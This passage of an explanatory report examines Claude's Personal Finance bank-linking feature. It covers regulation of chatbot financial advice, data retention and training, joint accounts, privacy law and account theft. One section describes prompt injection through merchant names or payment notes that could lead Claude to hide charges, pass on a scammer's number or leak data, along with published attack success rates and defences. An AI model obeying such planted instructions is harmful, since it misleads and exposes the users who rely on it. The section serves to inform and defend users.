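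Anthropic is interested in working with licensed professionals and regulated firms, which could eventually give users someone to hold responsible. For example, Claude might summarize a user's finances, and a registered adviser might then recommend investments and take on the legal duties. Era already has a registered subsidiary for this purpose. For now, Personal Finance doesn't come with a human adviser.

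### Is a disclaimer enough?

A disclaimer describes what users are getting, and neither feature can move money or make a trade, so users can check the guidance before acting. Strict rules could do harm. The Gibraltar law firm Hassans argues in *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) that regulating every general-purpose model would probably lead chatbots to refuse questions about money. That would most hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

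The case against relying on disclaimers is that people act on a chatbot's answer even when it carries one. Hassans points out that in a single conversation a chatbot can explain a product, set out the options and, when pressed, say what it would do in the user's position. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 named Vanguard investment products in 7% of its answers, although fewer than 3% of people had mentioned any specific investment by its ticker symbol. Takayanagi and colleagues found that users were poor at noticing bad advice, which makes a warning to be careful less useful.

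US law gives more support to the second view when a chatbot recommends securities. Under the 1987 guidance, a company is in the business of giving advice if it presents itself as an adviser, which a disclaimer helps it avoid. It also qualifies if it gives specific investment advice more than rarely, whatever it calls itself. The Act voids any contract term that waives its protections. No US court appears to have decided whether a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser, so the law is unsettled. Disclaimers matter less for questions about spending and debt because the Act usually doesn't cover them.

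### The British approach

The UK also regulates by activity, but it has begun an official debate about chatbots. Financial education and general guidance carry fewer obligations than a personal recommendation, which counts as regulated advice. Since April 2026, firms have been able to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest ready-made options to groups of people in similar circumstances.

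The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny. The FCA itself has warned companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them from authorisation, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It also expects AI companies to back up their disclaimers with practical safeguards.

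In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a report by one of its executive directors. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) says the review recommended a short study of the effects of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months. The review did not recommend bringing these chatbots within the FCA's remit now. After the study, the FCA could change its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave the rules as they are.

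Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at Britain's FCA, said in October that only 40% of people who use AI for advice realise they have no recourse if something goes wrong, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. She said the FCA's answer was to clarify the existing boundary between regulated and unregulated advice, not simply to expand its remit.

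## What happens to the data, and what could an attacker do?

Linking a bank account to Claude can leave copies of the user's transactions in several places outside the bank, and deleting one copy doesn't delete the others. Anthropic publishes how long it keeps conversations but doesn't appear to have published how long it keeps data from linked accounts. A thief who got into a user's Claude account could learn a lot about the user's finances but couldn't move any money through Personal Finance. The rules below are Anthropic's general rules for Claude and the ones it announced for Personal Finance in November.

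### Following one purchase

Suppose someone pays $45 at a pharmacy with a linked card and then asks Claude what they spent that month. A record of the payment may end up in five places:

| Place | Who controls it | How long it stays there | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | The bank | Usually years | The customer generally can't |
| Plaid | Plaid | Not announced for links to Claude | Plaid Portal or a privacy request |
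| Anthropic's store of linked data, if it keeps one | Anthropic | Not announced | Not announced; unlinking stops new data |
| The conversation | The user and Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Delete the conversation |
| Claude's memory | The user and Anthropic | Claude shouldn't save it there | Edit or delete the entry in settings |

The bank would have its record whether or not the customer used Claude, and it keeps such records for years, partly because of federal record-keeping rules.

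People can use Plaid Portal to delete the data Plaid holds about them. The portal may not show everything for people who opted into one of Plaid's newer, faster ways of connecting, so they may have to use Plaid's Privacy Request Form or send an email instead. Plaid accepts the form from anywhere in the world.

OpenAI says that when a user disconnects an account from ChatGPT, it deletes the synced data within 30 days. It says Plaid deletes the data associated with that connection in the same period, although Plaid may keep some information where the law allows or requires it. Anthropic may have a similar arrangement with Plaid but doesn't appear to have announced one.

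Little is known about what Anthropic itself stores. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives retention periods for conversations, feedback and rule violations, but none for linked bank data. The company says only that it keeps personal data in general for as long as "reasonably necessary". Claude can build a spending dashboard that the user keeps adjusting, so the dashboard's figures are presumably stored between visits. It is also unclear whether they are deleted when the user unlinks the bank.

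Pplware's *Claude já pode aceder à sua conta bancária*, a Portuguese article, points out that unlinking an account doesn't necessarily remove what Claude has written about it in the chat history. If Claude's answer mentioned a pharmacy, for example, the user has to delete that conversation separately. The deleted conversation disappears from the history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days.

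There are exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety checks for up to seven. It can also keep chats longer to comply with the law or resolve a dispute.

Feedback is a more likely exception for someone asking about a budget. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. A user could easily press thumbs-down over a wrong spending total, and that chat may also list their rent, salary and medical bills.

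### What Claude remembers

Claude is designed not to remember chats that used linked accounts, but it can remember what the user says about money in other chats. If someone mentions a $9,000 debt while asking for help with a cover letter, Claude could bring it up later.

By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of Claude's memory, but its published examples of excluded subjects don't include personal finances. Users can read, edit or delete each saved memory in the settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and they can pause or reset memory.

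A connector from another company can add another copy of the user's data. Era's *5 things your AI remembers and your budget app doesn't* promotes a shared memory that every assistant the user approves can read. If the memory holds the fact that a couple splits the rent 60/40, for example, the user doesn't have to explain it again to ChatGPT or Gemini, but more companies may receive the information.

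### When Anthropic can train on a question about money

AI companies use some conversations to train later models. A model can occasionally reproduce text from its training data, though it is unlikely to repeat a pharmacy bill that appeared there only once. The more certain problem is that training is hard to undo. If a user turns off the training setting, Anthropic stops using their chats in future training, but it doesn't remove them from training already under way or from finished models.

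The rules in September treated connectors differently from conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company doesn't train on raw content from connectors, but may include data if it is "directly copied into your conversation". It doesn't say whether this covers a figure that Claude repeats in its answer. Anthropic uses the entire conversation when training is on, so it is safer to assume that it does.

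Anthropic's November promise not to train on conversations covers only those inside Personal Finance's own section, which it calls the hub.

The same question can therefore fall under different rules. If a user opens the hub and asks why a gym charged them twice, Anthropic won't train on the conversation. If they paste the two charges from a bank statement into an ordinary chat and ask there, Anthropic may train on the conversation if their training setting is on. If they ask in an ordinary chat with Era connected, Anthropic won't train on the raw list of transactions, but it may train on the question and Claude's reply, which might name the gym and the amount.

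Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, calls this difference a privacy gap and recommends checking the settings before pasting in a statement. Users can also use an incognito chat, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude even if the training setting is on.

OpenAI makes no special promise for Finances in ChatGPT. Its ordinary training setting applies, and Engadget notes that this setting allows training by default. Anthropic's promise is clearly better for the user, but it applies only inside the hub. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic, which had previously needed users to opt in before it could train on their chats, could now do so unless they opted out. The two companies' defaults are therefore much alike outside the hub.

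Even with the setting off, Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, and it may train on feedback after separating it from the user's identity. The company doesn't appear to have explained whether its promise about the hub overrides these exceptions. Until it does, it is safer for users who want to keep a hub conversation out of training to avoid the feedback buttons there.

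When Anthropic trains on chats, it keeps them for up to five years, separated from the user's identity. Anthropic also says it uses automated tools to filter out or obscure sensitive data. These tools should help with account numbers but may help less with a list of purchases, because an employer's name, a child's school and a local gym can together identify a person even if each looks harmless.

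### What purchases reveal

Ridhi Shetty, a lawyer at the US campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to OpenAI's feature when it came out in May. She told the news site The Record that financial data can reveal "deeply personal details about a person's life, habits, vulnerabilities, and relationships" even if the chatbot can't see full account numbers or change anything (*Experts warn of privacy risks*).

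A single $45 pharmacy payment reveals little, but the same payment every month alongside bills from a cancer clinic suggests cancer treatment. Regular donations to a mosque or church suggest the user's religion. A new monthly payment to a divorce lawyer may reveal a possible divorce that the user hasn't told their family about.

Banks and any budgeting apps the user has linked already have these records. But a chatbot can quickly combine them with whatever else the user has told it and draw conclusions. For example, someone may have discussed insomnia, an argument with their boss and a job application with the same assistant that can now see their salary.

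Many of the people sharing this data may not have done so before. According to Plaid figures cited by Ehsan, almost two in three Americans who had used Plaid to connect an account to an AI assistant were new to personal finance apps that run on the service.

Shetty also worried about advertising. She noted that OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it might eventually use financial data to target adverts, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". OpenAI generally responds to privacy concerns by saying that users stay in control, since they can disconnect accounts, delete conversations and erase financial memories. They can also use a temporary chat, in which ChatGPT doesn't access their accounts.

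Anthropic keeps adverts and sponsored recommendations out of Personal Finance. It also says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it doesn't sell users' data and that Claude remains free of adverts. These commitments cover what Anthropic will do with the data, but they don't change how much the data reveals if someone else gets hold of it.

Anthropic could also change its terms later. Spider's Web's *Wpuścisz Claude'a do swojego banku?* (2026), a Polish article, warns that a technology company can do this with a single update to its privacy policy. For example, Anthropic changed its policy on training with user data in 2025, although it announced the change in advance and let users refuse.

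### Accounts with two owners

Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warned that linking joint accounts or custodial accounts (which adults manage for children) to ChatGPT can expose a spouse's or child's financial information without their consent, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*. The same concern applies to Claude if a bank lets one owner link a joint account alone.

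If a husband links the couple's joint account, Claude can see his wife's purchases, and she may not know. He could already work out from the bank statements where she goes on Thursdays, but asking Claude takes less effort. That could be dangerous in a marriage where one person monitors or controls the other.

She also has less control over the data than her husband does. The conversations are in his Claude account, so she can't delete them or tell from her own account that they exist. Some banks let customers review connected apps, but that helps only if the bank shows her the links he made.

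OpenAI's help page says users choose which accounts to connect, but it doesn't mention the accounts' other owners. Anthropic's Non-User Privacy Policy explains the privacy rights of people who have no Claude account but whose data Anthropic handles. The wife in this example may therefore be able to make a request, but she would first have to find out that Anthropic had her data.

Couples can avoid some of this by agreeing on which accounts to link, or by linking only individual ones. If they linked only individual accounts, Claude would miss any shared bills paid from the joint account.

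### Which privacy law applies?

The main US privacy law for financial data is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It requires financial institutions to protect customers' personal information, tell customers how they share it and let them refuse some kinds of sharing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the security rules for many companies that aren't banks. A covered company must have a written security programme, with measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and must tell the FTC about a serious breach affecting at least 500 people.

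It is unclear whether the Act covers Anthropic. Its definition of a financial institution includes banks as well as companies "significantly engaged" in processing financial data or giving financial advice. Plaid fits this description well. Anthropic now does both to some extent, but it could argue that household budgeting is a tiny part of its business. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question for a general-purpose chatbot.

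Some of the Act's limits can apply even to a company that isn't a financial institution. When a financial institution shares customer data with the customer's consent, the recipient can generally use it only for the purpose the customer agreed to. This might prevent a chatbot company from using transaction data for an unrelated purpose, but that depends heavily on the wording of the consent screen. Individuals can't sue under the Act, so they rely on regulators to enforce it.

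The FTC's broader power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices certainly covers Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic trained on conversations in the hub after promising not to, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. The agency warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their privacy terms to allow new uses of data could also break the law. This partly addresses the concern about policy changes, but the FTC has to discover the problem and decide to act.

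CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry started before Anthropic released Personal Finance, and nothing public connects it to either company's bank-linking feature.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on sharing bank data would have set stronger limits, but the whole rule is on hold. It would have stopped apps from selling the data or using it for targeted advertising, and would have required them to get the customer's permission again each year.

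Christensen (2026), writing as a financial counsellor, takes a similar view of the law in *Four Things to Consider Before You Connect Your Bank Account to AI*. She says the rules are still catching up and it isn't always clear whether a company can use financial data to train AI or target adverts.

### If someone steals the Claude account

Someone who takes over a Claude account with linked banks can't use Personal Finance to send money, because the bank link doesn't allow transfers. They can still read old conversations and probably ask new questions. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, discussed the same risk with ChatGPT in The Record. She called view-only access "meaningfully safer" than an agent that can move money, but said it "does not mean low-risk" because a thief could see the victim's balances, spending, debts and financial history in one place.

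The thief could then use that information to steal money another way, by phoning the victim and posing as the bank's fraud department. A caller who knows where someone banks, when their salary arrives and what they bought yesterday can sound convincing. Knowing the last four digits of an account number would make the call even more believable.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told The Record that gathering financial data on one platform creates a valuable target for account thieves. Personal Finance accepts up to 16 banks, so a single stolen login could expose nearly everything a household earns and spends. Without a chatbot, a thief would have to break into several bank accounts to learn as much.

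Most of the defences are ordinary. Kelley recommends multi-factor authentication, logging out of other sessions, and deleting chats and memories no longer needed. Someone who signs in to Claude through an email or Google account needs to protect that account just as carefully. Anthropic's *Claude*, an index of help pages, lists guides to managing active sessions and logging out of all of them. Logging out of all sessions is the first thing to do if a phone goes missing. Unlinking the banks would stop Claude from fetching new transactions, but it wouldn't delete old conversations.

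A thief could also attack one of the companies that hold the data. The Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper, gives the example of SitusAMC, which handles property loans and mortgages for major banks. Hackers breached it in 2025, and the banks' customers could have had their data exposed even if they had done everything right. Anyone who links an account to Claude also depends on the security of both Plaid and Anthropic, whatever settings they choose in the app.

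### Instructions hidden in a transaction

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text where an AI model will read it, hoping that the model will treat it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's question and the data needed to answer it as one stream of text. The model can usually tell a request from a label on a payment, but not always.

Bank data contains text written by strangers. A business chooses the name that appears on a card statement, and someone who sends a payment may be able to add a note. If Claude reads that text while answering a question about spending, an attacker can use it to get a message to Claude without stealing a password.

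The most likely harm is a misleading answer. Claude might leave a suspicious charge out of its list or assure the user that it was legitimate. It might also pass on false advice, such as to call a scammer's phone number instead of the bank's. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the user would make the payment or the call themselves.

Leaking data is harder because Claude would have to be able to send information somewhere the attacker could see it, such as by email or through a website. If Claude could use only the bank link in that conversation, an instruction to send the user's balances elsewhere would fail. The risk grows when the same conversation has other connectors, especially ones that can send messages or change records. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which other tools Claude can use in the hub.

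Transfers could also become possible again through a different connector, such as Mercury's, which can request payments. Mercury requires a person to approve each payment, which is an important protection, but it works only if the person reads the request before approving it.

An attacker would face practical obstacles. To get text into a stranger's bank records, they would usually have to make a payment or persuade the person to buy something, which costs money and leaves a trail. Names on card statements are also short, which limits what an attacker can write. Plaid tidies the bank's description and supplies its own version of the merchant's name. An app that gives its model only the tidied name exposes the model to less of a stranger's text. It isn't known which version Claude sees.

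AI companies defend against prompt injection by training models to ignore instructions that appear in data, scanning incoming text for signs of an attack, and requiring the user's approval before the model does anything risky. Limiting the model's tools is the most dependable defence because it restricts what the model can do even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

No published test appears to have measured how well Personal Finance resists these attacks. Anthropic has published results for its browser extension, a different product that lets Claude read and act on web pages. In August 2025, attacks on the extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's added safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, even when the attacker could adapt and try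 repeatedly.

That was a large improvement, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But web pages give an attacker much more room than bank records do, so the figures don't show how likely an attack on Personal Finance users is to succeed. Anthropic said a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

Users can protect themselves by distrusting any phone number, link or payment request in Claude's answer, and by contacting the bank through its own app or the number on the card. They can also reduce the risk by asking about money in a conversation without other connectors.

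### Getting help without linking an account

Christensen suggests first trying the bank's own AI assistant, if there is one. The bank already has the data, so the customer doesn't share anything new. But the assistant may not have information about accounts at other banks.

She also recommends giving a chatbot rounded numbers and broad categories. This is enough for many questions. Someone who tells Claude that they take home about $4,200 a month, pay $1,500 in rent and spend roughly $850 on everything else can get a reasonable savings plan without revealing where they shop. Claude would need the individual transactions to find a forgotten subscription.
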